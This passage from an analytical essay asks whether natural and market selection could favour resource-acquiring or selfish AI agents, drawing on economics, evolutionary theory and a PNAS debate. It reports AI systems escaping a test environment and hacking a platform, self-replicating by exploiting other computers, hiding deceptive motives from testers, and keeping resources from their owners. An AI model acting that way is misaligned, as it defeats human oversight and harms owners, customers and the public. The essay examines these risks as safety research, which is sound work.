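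### Profit without a plan

Economists had a version of this argument long before anyone applied it to AI. *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (Alchian, 1950) is about how markets can direct resources sensibly when firms can't foresee the results of their decisions. In one illustration, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads chosen at random, and only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where people will still be driving later, although none of the travellers knows. If somebody moves the petrol to another road, the remaining traffic will be on that road instead, even though no driver has changed route.

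Alchian applied the same reasoning to wages. Suppose wages rise and every employer tells a researcher that they haven't adjusted their workforce. After the rise, firms that happen to use less labour have lower costs than the others and are more likely to survive, so the average surviving firm uses less labour than the average firm did before, even if no firm changes its methods.

In Alchian's account, imitation plays the role of heredity. Firms copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, such as a conventional price markup, often without knowing why it works. They also make mistakes in copying, and other firms copy the mistakes that turn out to be improvements. A habit of reinvesting could spread through an industry this way without anyone deciding that the industry should grow.

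Alchian also warned against assuming that every survivor is skilled, using an example from the mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the loser of the first toss catches up. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. Similarly, an old firm with large reserves may owe its position to selection for some useful trait or just to luck, and one can't tell which without knowing how many firms started.

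### Who keeps the wealth?

Economists later proved theorems about this process for investors. In the simplest model, each trader consumes part of their wealth every period and bets the rest on what will happen next. Wealth moves from traders who bet badly to traders who bet well. This changes each trader's share of resources without any trader needing offspring or imitators. Partly for this reason, Blume and Easley (2008) stress in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* that their models are "distinctly not biological".

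Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, give each trader i a survival index:

sᵢ = log βᵢ − Σ ρ log(ρ/ρᵢ)

The discount factor βᵢ measures the trader's patience. It lies between 0 and 1, and in the simplest case it is the fraction of wealth the trader saves each period. The sum is over every event that could happen next, where ρ is the event's true probability and ρᵢ is the probability the trader gives it. The sum is zero if the trader's beliefs are correct and positive otherwise. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market eventually vanishes, meaning their consumption shrinks towards zero.

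Suppose two traders bet on a fair coin. One knows the coin is fair and saves 95% of their wealth each period. The other thinks heads has a 60% chance, but saves 98%. The mistake lowers the second trader's index by about 0.020, while the extra saving raises it by log(0.98/0.95), or about 0.031. The mistaken trader therefore ends up with nearly all the wealth. Saving in this example corresponds to reinvestment by the fast agents.

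Blume and Easley showed in 1992 that if all traders save at the same rate, those who maximise the expected logarithm of their next-period wealth eventually own everything, as Sandroni recounts in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (2000). This strategy differs from seeking the highest average return, which can be so aggressive that it hurts growth. For example, a bet that is equally likely to double a trader's wealth or take away 60% of it returns 20% on average. But one win and one loss leave the trader with 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 of the starting amount, so someone who keeps betting all their money this way will almost certainly be ruined.

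If nobody uses the logarithmic rule, the 1992 result doesn't guarantee that the best forecasters win. Sandroni showed that they do win if traders are equally patient and choose how much to save. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, then proved that in complete markets, where people can bet separately on every possible event, who survives depends only on traders' patience and beliefs, not on their attitudes to risk.

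### Where the theorems fail

Blume and Easley show that the result can fail when markets are incomplete, as real markets are. For example, irrationally optimistic traders may push an asset's price so high that well-informed traders prefer to consume now and save less. The optimists save more and end up with the wealth. The result also assumes that the economy can't grow without limit. In the 2008 survey, Blume and Easley show that if total resources grow fast enough, survival also depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to each trader.

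The case for firms is weaker still, as Blume and Easley explain in *Market Competition and Selection* (2007). Dutta and Radner studied firms that maximise the expected value of the dividends paid to their owners. Such a firm never keeps more than a certain amount in reserve, so a run of losses eventually bankrupts it. Firms that follow other rules, presumably including some that let their reserves keep growing, have a chance of surviving indefinitely. After a long time, nearly all the surviving firms may be ones that did not maximise value for their owners. This is the result in economics closest to resource acquisition that nobody intends, because firms that build up reserves can outlast firms that pay the dividends owners would have preferred.

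*Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (Blume and Easley, 2002) found that selection among firms need not lead to the same outcome as assuming that all firms maximise profits. As capital moves towards the more profitable firms, prices change, and a different kind of firm may become the most profitable. The process may never settle down, and inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones.

Good judgement can even make a group more vulnerable. In the model in *Darwinian Adverse Selection* (2015), all rational investors choose the same portfolio because it gives each of them the best chance of survival, so a deep enough crash ruins them all. Irrational investors each have worse odds, but some survive the crash because their portfolios vary.

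Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025), in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, study which learning algorithms survive in such markets. They measure an algorithm's regret, which is how far its growth falls short of the best fixed strategy in hindsight. An algorithm survives only if its regret never exceeds any competitor's by more than some constant. An algorithm whose regret grows only as the logarithm of time, usually an excellent result, still ends up with none of the wealth if it competes with a Bayesian learner that is choosing among finitely many hypotheses, one of them true. But if none of the hypotheses is exactly right, the Bayesian's share of the wealth shrinks to zero, however small the error. A designer can't ensure that an algorithm survives just by making it good, because its survival depends on which other algorithms are in the market.

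### When acquiring more doesn't pay

In the markets these theorems describe, as in the translation market, wealth helps agents gain more wealth. Even there, the fast type may fail to spread by chance. Suppose there is room for only 1,000 agents, and each leaves a random number of successors every month, averaging 1.048 for a fast agent and 1 for a slow one. If those numbers follow a Poisson distribution, the usual textbook model, a single fast agent's line dies out about 91% of the time. The lines of all ten fast agents die out about 39% of the time. Farzulla adds that a large population doesn't always remove this problem, since a few units may dominate it or a common shock may hit everyone.

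Fitness can also depend on how common a type is, which biologists call **frequency dependence**. The fast agents grow by winning customers, and that gets harder when most of their rivals are fast too. If their monthly growth falls by one percentage point for every ten points of market share they gain, it starts at about 10% and drops to the slow type's 5% when they hold half the market. Their share then stays at half, because they would grow more slowly than the slow type if it rose and faster if it fell.

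Returns that fall with size can stop them much earlier. Suppose a fast agent grows at 10% a month until it is ten times its original size, then at 5% because it has run out of easy customers. It reaches that size after about 24 months. By then the fast type's share has risen from 1% to about 3%, where it stays even though the agents keep reinvesting.

People can also impose **penalties on growth**. Farzulla treats fitness as a baseline rate multiplied by a survival factor between 0 and 1, so a type that grows quickly can still be unfit if it is often shut down. If owners or regulators shut down 5% of the fast type's computing power each month, its growth factor becomes 1.10 × 0.95 = 1.045, which is less than the slow type's 1.05. The slow type grows faster once the monthly loss exceeds 4.5%, the same threshold as for imperfect heredity. But the penalty has to target the fast type, because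 shutting down 5% of both types' computing power would slow the whole market and leave the ratio of their growth factors unchanged.

All these cases assume that a type grows by gaining resources, but **fitness may depend on something else**. *Theory of collective learning in populations of adaptive agents* (Jung, Asnacios and colleagues, 2026) models agents, which could represent tiny robots, that meet in pairs and compare scores on a reward chosen by a designer, such as how well they move in a certain direction. The higher scorer is more likely to pass its settings to the other, and small random changes keep the settings varied. This is selection, because settings are inherited and some spread more than others, but a robot that hoarded battery power would spread its settings only if hoarding raised its score.

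The owners of the translation agents could do something similar by copying settings from whichever agents translate most accurately and giving every agent the same amount of computing power. In the Price equation, the selection effect then depends on the covariance between reinvestment and accuracy. If there is none, selection doesn't favour reinvesting. But if the accurate agents also happen to reinvest more, the habit will spread along with their accuracy, even though the owners never looked at it.

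## Does AI development meet the conditions for natural selection?

An owner who copies the settings of the most accurate translation agents is breeding them, much as a farmer breeds cattle. AI companies do something similar when they choose which models to build on and which to withdraw. People disagree about whether this makes AI development a case of natural selection, and about how much we could conclude if it did.

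According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), modern AI already has what evolution needs, because people can copy models, models can vary, and some variants perform in ways that make people more likely to reuse them. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, but they argue in *The Selfish Machine* that these conditions are too minimal to show on their own that AI will become selfish.

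### More Darwinian and less Darwinian

Their objection builds on a 2009 book by Godfrey-Smith, which replaces the yes-or-no test with a "Darwinian space". Each population has a position along several dimensions, and O’Connor (2012), in *Peter Godfrey-Smith, Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, lists five:

- how faithfully offspring inherit their parents' traits
- how much variation there is
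- how strongly members compete with one another
- how smooth the fitness landscape is, meaning whether small changes in a trait make only small differences to fitness
- how far success depends on an individual's own properties, such as the length of its limbs, and not on outside events, such as a lightning strike.

Populations that score well on these dimensions are paradigm cases, which can evolve new and useful structures. The cells in an animal's body are a marginal case. They divide and differ, but the number of descendants a cell leaves depends largely on factors outside it. Godfrey-Smith calls such a population "de-Darwinized".

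Boudry and Friederich think AI development is far from a paradigm case of natural selection. Organisms mostly change in small steps, with at most about one lasting error for every ten billion DNA letters copied, whereas an engineer can replace a whole design at once, with some idea of what the new one will do. AI developers also borrow from one another, so improvements in one lineage soon appear in others. Most importantly, people influence which variants exist and choose which ones to keep.

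The point about borrowing is the least convincing. Bacteria also pass genes between lineages, which helps antibiotic resistance spread. Borrowing makes it harder to tell which lineage is doing best, but it can make a useful trait spread faster.

The framework also gives no exact scores. O'Connor imagines one population with a moderately smooth fitness landscape and another whose landscape is half flat and half rugged. The two landscapes could be equally smooth on average, yet the populations would evolve differently. Godfrey-Smith responds to such problems by using only rough ratings, such as high and low. Placing AI far from the paradigm is therefore a judgement, though foresighted choice is a good reason for it.

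### Dogs, cats and AI systems

Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats only partly qualify, because most choose their own mates. Dogs qualify more fully, and breeders have made many breeds meek and obedient by killing aggressive dogs or preventing them from mating. Dog breeding meets all of Lewontin's conditions, yet it often produces the opposite of selfishness.

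Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks switches between two meanings of "natural selection". His case that AI will evolve uses a minimal definition, which also covers dog breeding, but his conclusion that AI will become selfish draws on unguided selection in the wild. So far, people have decided which AI systems to develop and release, and GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models and making slightly different copies of itself.

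Whether a domesticated animal or AI system is safe depends on what its breeders want. Some people breed dogs to be vicious, and an army might want the most lethal weapon system it can get.

An AI system that understands how people select it might hide its selfish motives. Boudry and Friederich reply that such a system must already be selfish, so deception can't explain how it became selfish. For natural selection to produce selfishness, the trait would have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it, and they have seen no compelling reason to expect that. Their argument is only about where selfishness comes from, so it doesn't rule out Christiano's combined account, in which training produces some influence-seeking systems for other reasons and selection then helps them spread.

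Boudry and Friederich also concede that they would expect the dangers Hendrycks describes if AI systems went feral, as animals do when they escape and breed on their own. Such systems would copy themselves without supervision and compete for computing power and money. They add that an intelligent system might instead plan its own evolution, in which case selection still wouldn't be blind.

But planned evolution can also go wrong, as *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) shows with a mathematical model. Each member of a population takes one of two actions, and only those whose action suits the current environment leave offspring. If action A succeeds 70% of the time, a lineage grows fastest when 70% of its members choose A. A lineage that splits evenly between the two actions falls about 8% further behind the fastest-growing one in a typical generation.

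Lo and Zhao compare three ways such a population can adapt after the environment changes. If behaviour is fixed at birth, the population adapts only as well-suited members multiply. If learning is effective enough, the population adapts faster when offspring inherit what their parents learned, and faster still when each member also generates several variants of itself, tests them and keeps the best.

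However, the tests may measure the wrong thing. If they reward an even split when the environment favours 70%, generating more variants only brings the population to the even split sooner, while its test scores improve. Natural selection can eventually correct the error, though perhaps slowly. In this model, the correct behaviour is whatever makes the lineage grow fastest, so the correction may not bring behaviour any closer to what people want.

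### Can competition make a technology safer?

Hendrycks expects competition to push companies towards riskier AI even if they would prefer to be careful. In reply, Boudry and Friederich compare AI with two other dangerous technologies, one of which is aviation. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers care about safety and partly because of regulation. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures at the airline, and the costly legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy.

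Nuclear power became one of the safest energy sources, measured by deaths per unit of energy, including deaths from accidents, although critics had predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would erode safety standards.

Both examples depend on customers, regulators and courts punishing unsafe designs, and Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that this may be harder with AI. A reactor can fail in a limited number of well-understood ways, whereas a general-purpose AI system can do harm in many unrelated ways, and its developers don't fully understand how it works. Boudry and Friederich reply that breeders worked for centuries without knowing any genetics. The breeders were still doing the selecting even when their experiments went wrong, as when a new potato variety turned out to be poisonous.

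These replies support the narrow conclusion that competition doesn't automatically favour selfish AI. The aviation example is weaker evidence that competition will favour safe AI. A plane crash is obvious and people can usually trace it to an airline, but customers may never learn that an AI agent cheated someone else on their behalf.

### What developers keep

In *The Resource Frame*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2026) reaches a similar view by asking what survives each round of development. He explains that every ancestor of every living organism survived long enough to reproduce, so evolution organised organisms' abilities around survival. AI developers instead keep parameters, architectures, training procedures and datasets that lead to good performance, and they don't normally reward a system for staying in existence.

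Many AI systems have no lasting individual that could preserve itself. A company can start a model for one task and stop it afterwards, or combine dozens of models for a few minutes. Copies can pool what they learn, so the knowledge outlasts any particular copy.

Drexler worries more about AI that people select because it pleases them. Social media algorithms that maximise engagement can cause addiction and polarisation while doing what their developers selected them to do. Language models can also imitate the pursuit of power, since their training text often describes people pursuing it. Drexler thinks developers can change these learned patterns more easily than they could change a basic drive to survive.

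Drexler argues that survival drives don't emerge by default, and that some designs can be highly capable and still easy to steer. The existence of such designs refutes the claim that all capable AI must be dangerous, but it is a weaker answer to the selection argument, which is about which designs spread. To spread, a steerable design also has to win users from its rivals. Being useful to people sometimes includes acquiring resources. For example, an owner who wants profit may prefer the translation agent that reinvests, even if the agent has no interest in its own survival.

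### The exchange in *PNAS*

In 2026 Boudry wrote a letter to *PNAS* disputing how close AI is to the ecosystem setting that Müller and colleagues warn about. The letter condenses an essay, Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*

Müller and colleagues object that the comparison with domestication assumes central control, whereas anyone can copy and modify an openly available model. Even if its developer selects for obedience, a platform may later select for engagement or for getting past filters. Boudry replies that selection by many people is still domestication, as when thousands of people with different aims produced the medieval crop varieties and dog breeds. Boudry adds that such diversity makes it less likely that one selfish type will take over, and that if some people breed AI for bad purposes, those purposes still belong to the people, as when tobacco companies design addictive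 cigarettes.

That reply settles whether selection is blind, but resource acquisition can also spread through deliberate selection. For example, a fraudster who runs a hundred agents and copies the one that steals the most money is, in Boudry's sense, breeding them for resource acquisition.

The two sides also disagree about the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which AI agents rewrite their own code and the successful versions produce further ones. Müller and colleagues see it as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry points out that its designers chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents reproduce. He also argues that smarter AI need not be harder to control, since chess programs far surpassed human players without becoming any less obedient. But chess programs only choose moves, so they provide little evidence about agents that can use a browser and rent servers.

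In their July 2026 reply, Müller and colleagues argue that breeding can fail even under human control. As systems become more complex, testers can judge them only by their behaviour, and may miss a rare catastrophic failure. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They say this ability didn't evolve, but could make uncontrolled evolution possible. Since the possible harm includes the collapse of society, they want regulators to act before the danger is certain.

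In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry objects that precaution can also do harm, and blames opposition to genetically modified "golden rice" for tens of thousands of cases of blindness and stunted growth. Boudry also argues that a deceptive language model serves no interest of its own, because its future spread doesn't depend on whether the deception works. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier essay, where Boudry says that companies retrain models that appear deceptive and select against the behaviour in later releases. If companies do this, deceptive tendencies that testers miss are more likely to persist than those they catch, regardless of the model's goals.

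Boudry nevertheless supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, and considers it plausible that some will eventually get loose anyway. Boudry thinks the result would probably be a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a true catastrophe. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because *The Selfish Machine* lists most computer viruses as marginal cases of selection, since they don't mutate.

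A reader responded to Boudry's essay by citing the 2026 incident in which agents running on OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The escape shows that developers can lose control of what agents do. Open selection would also require the escaped agents to keep copying themselves, with lasting differences that affected how well the copies spread.

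### Models, fine-tuned versions, prompts and memories

Whether the conditions hold depends on what is supposed to be evolving. A developer trains a base model from scratch, and other people can fine-tune it by training it further for a particular purpose. An agent built on either kind of model also has prompts, which are written instructions, and may have a memory where it records what it has learned.

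**Variation** is easy to find in all four. Base models are relatively few, but they differ a lot because each is a separate design. There are far more fine-tuned versions. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, where one IBM model had 146 derivatives. Developers can also combine models. Sakana AI's *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* merged a mathematics specialist with a model trained to act as an agent, and the result was good at both mathematics and web shopping. Anyone can reword a prompt, and agents that start out identical build up different memories as they do different work.

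**Heredity** is clearest in fine-tuning. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) represents repeated fine-tuning as a family tree in which each version starts from its parent's parameters. In the Hugging Face data, members of the same family had more similar descriptions than models picked at random. But two versions of the same parent usually resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. Deliberate changes can produce this pattern, unlike random copying errors. For example, if two developers each adapt a twelve-language model to work only in English, their versions will match each other and differ from the original.

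Heredity is weaker between generations of base models. A company that trains a successor from scratch reuses data, code and ideas, but not the old parameters, and its rivals may use many of the same ideas. People can copy a prompt word for word. An agent's memory can last as long as the agent, but reaches other agents only if someone, or the agent itself, copies it. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of systems that improve themselves, Wen (2026) concludes that these systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at making further ones. Researchers haven't yet shown that this improvement can continue without limit or reliably speed up.

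**Differential fitness** is harder to establish. IBM's model had eighteen direct descendants, only two of which had descendants of their own, and one of those two had many more than the other. Some versions clearly have more descendants than others, but a famous developer or an early release date could explain that as well as any trait of the model itself.

Laufer and colleagues also found consistent trends in fine-tuned models, which drift towards English and have documentation about half as long as their parents'. The licence changes in 15% of parent-child pairs, usually to a more permissive one and sometimes in apparent breach of the parent's terms, so the original developer has limited control over a model's descendants. These trends are differences between parents and children, which belong to the transmission part of the Price equation, not the selection part. To detect selection, a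 researcher would have to show that models with some trait leave more descendants than models without it. The traits in this study are also entries in a model's description, not behaviours such as acquiring resources.

A prompt's fitness depends on the model it is used with, so its advantage may disappear when the developer changes the model. An agent may keep a memory because it is useful, but that affects selection among agents only if the memory makes people or other agents more likely to copy or keep that agent.

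| What varies | Weakest condition in 2026 | What would move it towards open selection |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | Heredity, because successors often start with new parameters | AI systems design and release their successors by criteria that nobody reviews |
| Fine-tuned versions | Differential fitness, because it is unclear which traits lead to more descendants | Versions pay for their own computing power and release variants of themselves |
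| Prompts | Differential fitness, because a prompt's advantage depends on the model that reads it | Agents rewrite prompts and pass them on, and the ones that spread best survive |
| Agent memory | Heredity, because a memory often stays with one agent | Agents copy their memories into new agents that they start themselves |

### When does a system become a lineage?

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a second letter about the *PNAS* paper, argue that regulators can't use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone makes it measurable. They propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that looks for five properties in an AI system and its surroundings:

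- It can start new instances of itself.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later versions.
- It has ways to vary, such as rewriting or merging.
- Something selects among the variants, such as a benchmark, market performance or success at evading controls.
- It has access to the outside world, for example through a browser or a cloud account.

Rana and Singh cite Continual Harness, a system in which an agent revises its own prompt, skills and memory during one continuous run, as an example of why this is urgent. They would require developers of high-impact agents to record the descent of prompts, memories and merged models, and would make release depend on fixed limits. Agents couldn't obtain cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision, and developers would have to be able to revoke any variant and show in tests that it shuts down when told to.

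The letter sets out what to look for but gives no numbers, and the outcome depends on rates. As in the translation market, a system could have all five properties and still produce no lasting lineage if its owners reset it often enough. An assessor would need to know how much faster a variant spreads than its rivals and how often its traits are lost. The proposed records of descent could help measure both.

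## Does selection act on AI systems or on the people and firms that use them?

Selection could act on AI systems, on the firms and states that benefit from them, or on several of these at once, so anyone measuring how fast variants spread has to decide which variants to count. If a translation agent doubles its business, for example, the agent controls more computing power, the developer of its model earns more fees, the firm that owns the agent gains market share, and the state that taxes the firm collects more revenue.

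| Possible unit | What varies | What carries over | What counts as growth | Length of a generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent or prompt | Instructions, memory, tools, spending habits | Copies of text, settings and memories | More copies, or more money and computing power under its control | Minutes to months |
| Model | Parameters, training data, design | Parameters in fine-tuned versions; data and methods in successors | More users, more tasks, more derivatives | About a year for a commercial model |
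| Firm | Routines, and how much it delegates to AI | Routines that outlast the staff or that rivals imitate | Revenue, capital, market share | Years, though firms seldom have offspring |
| State | Laws, taxes, reliance on AI | Institutions and laws | Economic output, territory, military strength | Decades or more |
| Person paired with an AI system | How the two work together | Genes and upbringing, plus data copied from the parents' AI | Children who receive both | About 25 years or more |

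A firm or a state can gain resources by displacing others, even if it has no offspring. The biologist Paul Rainey compares one society displacing another to grey squirrels replacing red ones in parts of Britain. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), he argues that societies are not units of selection in the full sense, because they don't produce new societies that resemble them, the way a beehive produces new hives.

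### Firms that delegate more

The argument that selection acts on firms and states starts from their dependence on people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that the economy serves people fairly well because it depends on them as workers and customers. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and payments for labour have stayed at around 60% for over a century. If AI does the work more cheaply, firms need fewer workers, and people who lose their wages can buy less.

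Kulveit and colleagues, like Critch, expect firms that wait for human approval to fall behind. Investors also have a reason to move money into firms that rely on AI, because those firms can expand by renting computing power while their rivals have to find and train staff. More of the economy then comes under AI management, even if no AI system has the goal of acquiring resources or keeps any for itself.

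States face similar pressure from their military and economic rivals. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI-run businesses also depends less on its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to states funded mainly by oil revenue, whose governments need less cooperation from taxpayers.

Only part of this process is selection. In the Price equation, an increase in delegation belongs to the selection term if it happens because firms that delegate outgrow the others. If a cautious firm starts delegating because its managers fear falling behind, the increase belongs to the transmission term, because the firm itself has changed. Imitation could spread delegation well before many cautious firms go bankrupt.

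Delegation needn't make a firm's owners poorer. Kulveit and colleagues allow for "relative disempowerment", in which people stay wealthy but direct a shrinking share of the economy. In "absolute disempowerment", people struggle to afford necessities, for example because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. For owners to become that poor, they would have to lose control of what they own. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. Those entrepreneurs were also people, so this precedent is weak evidence that AI systems could take wealth from people altogether.

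*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that scenarios of this kind assume technological progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. But AI development still depends on people to build power stations and chip factories, and to buy what AI-run firms sell. They might stop doing these things if most of them were becoming destitute.

### Models that win customers

The rival view is that selection acts on the AI variants themselves, because users choose some and drop others. According to *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026), Anthropic's share of business spending on language models rose from 12% in 2023 to 40% in 2025, while OpenAI's fell from 50% to 27%. But only 11% of business teams changed provider in a year, while 66% upgraded to a newer model from a provider they already used. Businesses mostly add providers without dropping old ones, so market shares can change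 a lot with little switching. The slow translation agents also lost share while their holdings grew.

Businesses also have to replace models that providers retire. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) reports that this happens roughly every 12 months and lists output quality, speed and cost as the main constraints on choosing a successor. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, found that use of a new model rises quickly and levels off within weeks.

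The evidence on whether users stay loyal to one model is mixed. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) reports frequent turnover among the leading models, but also that most firms concentrate their use on one model. *State of AI* (2026), a study of usage on the model marketplace OpenRouter, finds that price alone explains little and that users tend to stay with the first model that solves a real problem for them. Individuals may switch between models more easily. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of technically minded people, 82.4% of 170 active users used at least two AI assistants.

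These studies show that some models spread faster than others, but they don't measure whether the successful ones acquire more resources. Customers who choose models on quality, speed and cost would spread a tendency to acquire resources only if it was correlated with one of these. The provider also does much of the selecting, because it decides which new version its existing customers can upgrade to. The fees that users pay for a popular model go to its developer, not to the model.

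Selection could favour acquisitiveness more directly in agents that control a budget, such as the translation agents that reinvest their fees. Users can also spread such habits by copying one another. In a simulation in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), users imitate the model and general instructions of peers who earn more. Copying can also preserve what an agent learned while working. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research lists this inheritance of acquired traits among the reasons AI could evolve faster than organisms.

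### When firms gain by restraining their agents

Selection among agents and selection among firms can pull in opposite directions. Suppose some translation agents return their spare computing power to a pool that their firm uses to win new business, while others keep it for themselves. Call them sharers and keepers. Keepers grow faster than sharers in the same firm, but they shrink the pool and so slow everybody down. If keepers hold a fraction k of the firm's computing power, the monthly growth factors are:

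sharers: 1.10 − 0.10k

keepers: 1.12 − 0.10k

Two firms, Strict and Lax, each have 100 units of computing power. Strict has audited its agents for years, so keepers hold 10 of its units. Lax has never audited its agents, and keepers hold 90. The table covers both firms for a month, up to Strict's next audit.

| | Strict | Lax | Both firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keepers' holdings at the start | 10 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
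| Keepers' holdings after a month | 11.1 of 109.2 | 92.7 of 102.8 | 103.8 of 212.0 |
| Change in keepers' share | 10.0% to 10.2% | 90.0% to 90.2% | 50.0% to 49.0% |

Keepers gain share inside each firm but lose it overall, because the firm with fewer keepers grows much faster. In the Price equation, selection between firms lowers the keepers' overall share by 1.2 percentage points, and selection within firms raises it by 0.2. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, divides the within-firm part into separate terms for selection among people, selection among AI agents, and interactions between the two groups.

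If Strict stopped auditing, keepers would hold half of its computing power after about ten years. Its advantage would gradually disappear, and selection between firms would weaken as the two became more alike. To hold keepers at 10%, each month Strict only has to find 1.6% of the computing power they hold and restore the sharing setting on it. If auditing doesn't slow Strict's growth, Strict will have about 98% of the two firms' computing power after five years, and keepers' share of the total will have fallen to 12%. Strict would still outgrow Lax if auditing cut its monthly growth by six percentage points.

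Harré uses the prisoner's dilemma to show how penalties can have a similar effect. Each player serves one year in jail if both cooperate and two if both defect. If only one defects, that player goes free and the other serves three years. Defecting therefore saves a year whatever the other player does. Harré adds a penalty that grows with a player's record of defections. Once the penalty exceeds one year, cooperating is always better. Monitoring and enforcement cost money, so in Harré's model such a rule spreads among firms only if it improves performance by more than it costs.

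Rainey reports a laboratory experiment that shows the same conflict in bacteria. Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell put equal numbers of red and green bacteria into each of 60 wells. The green ones grew faster. Every two days, they discarded half the wells and started two new ones from each of the rest. When they picked the surviving wells at random, green had taken over every well after 35 rounds. When they kept the wells closest to an equal mix, both colours persisted.

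The researchers had to eliminate half the wells every two days to achieve this. Markets eliminate firms far more slowly, but selection among agents could be quick. Harré notes that AI systems can adapt within milliseconds during training, while institutional rules take months or years to change. Bankruptcies alone may therefore come too late to keep acquisitive agents rare, and firms would need to restrain their own agents.

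Competition between firms also protects people only where harming them harms the firm. Strict's audits catch agents that take from Strict, but the firm has no competitive reason to stop an agent that cheats customers and hands over the proceeds. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar point about culture. Communities with ruinous practices used to lose out to others, and the practices disappeared with them. This limited the harm such practices could do, but it depended on people being the ones who spread them, and AI systems could eventually do that instead. Hendrycks adds that selection among groups encourages cooperation within a group but hostility towards outsiders. He expects all-AI groups to outcompete groups that include people if those people contribute nothing.

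### People and AI as one unit

Rainey expects continued selection for mixed wells to favour red and green bacteria that increasingly reproduce together. Something similar could happen to people and AI. If a law required every child to receive an AI device with a copy of what the parents' devices had learned, each person and device would form a pair that resembled the parents' pairs and differed from other pairs. If some pairs had more children than others, selection would act on the pairs, and Rainey expects the person and device to become more dependent on each other.

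Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, warns that people could become necessary but subordinate partners to AI, even though they built it. The comparison is with complex cells, which began when two kinds of microbe joined together. One gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell, and the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes.

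This process would take many human generations, and the inheritance might be weak. A developer that updates everyone's assistant at once removes many of the differences between families. Rainey acknowledges that today's language models mostly persist as shared infrastructure that changes the conditions in which people evolve, without forming lineages of human-AI pairs.

Businesses might become joint units sooner. Rainey observes that they vary and compete but don't ordinarily reproduce. If a business stored its routines, knowledge and decision rules in a portable AI system, somebody could copy the system elsewhere and hire new people to work with it. The new business would resemble its parent, as a franchise does, but would inherit far more than a brand and a manual. Competition would then favour businesses that copied themselves most reliably, and employees would tend to keep their jobs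 if they followed the system's routines.

### Who ends up with the resources?

If selection acts mainly on agents, those that keep resources accumulate them, leaving their owners with less. Owners can respond with audits, spending limits and resets. The records of descent that Rana and Singh propose would help owners find other copies that keep resources.

If selection acts mainly on models, the developers of popular models collect the revenue. Buyers could then change which models spread by testing for unwanted resource acquisition and refusing models that show it. This would work better if test results were public, since a single customer has little influence over what a developer releases.

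If selection acts on joint units of people and AI, much depends on who controls how those units are copied. Rainey worries that governments or religious groups could, for their own ends, alter what parents pass on to their children. Keeping this inheritance voluntary would make that harder. The equivalent safeguard for businesses would be to limit who may copy a complete AI-run operation.

If selection acts mainly on firms, restraining AI agents isn't enough. Strict ends up with nearly all the computing power because its agents are obedient. Its owners benefit as long as they control it, but everyone else may still lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing AI revenue, requiring human oversight of critical decisions and restricting AI ownership of assets. They expect these to be stopgaps, because the more profit a rule costs firms, the more reason they have to evade it.

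Like Bostrom, Kulveit and colleagues doubt that one country could sustain such measures alone, and think the measures need international coordination to succeed. Redistribution also creates a problem, because citizens who live on payments from a state that no longer needs their taxes or labour depend on its goodwill and have less power to demand it.

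## Is training itself a form of selection?

Before firms and customers choose among models, training has already made some behaviours common and others rare. In reinforcement learning, a language model writes several answers to a prompt, a checking program or another model scores each one, and an update adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. In the optimality argument, this process is a search for a policy that earns more reward. It also fits the selection argument, because the update can raise reward only by changing how often the model behaves in one way or another.

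### The Price equation inside a training run

Soubki and colleagues derive the Price equation for a model in training. Their population consists of pairs of a prompt and a response the model might give. A pair's "offspring" is the same pair after a training update, with a higher or lower probability.

- s is the trait score of a pair, such as 1 if the response flatters the user and 0 if it doesn't.
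- T is the trait level, the average of s over all pairs, weighted by their probabilities.
- ω is a pair's probability after the update divided by its probability before. It plays the part of fitness.

The trait level after the update is the average of ω(s + Δs), taken over the old probabilities, where Δs is any change in the pair's own score. Subtracting the old level gives:

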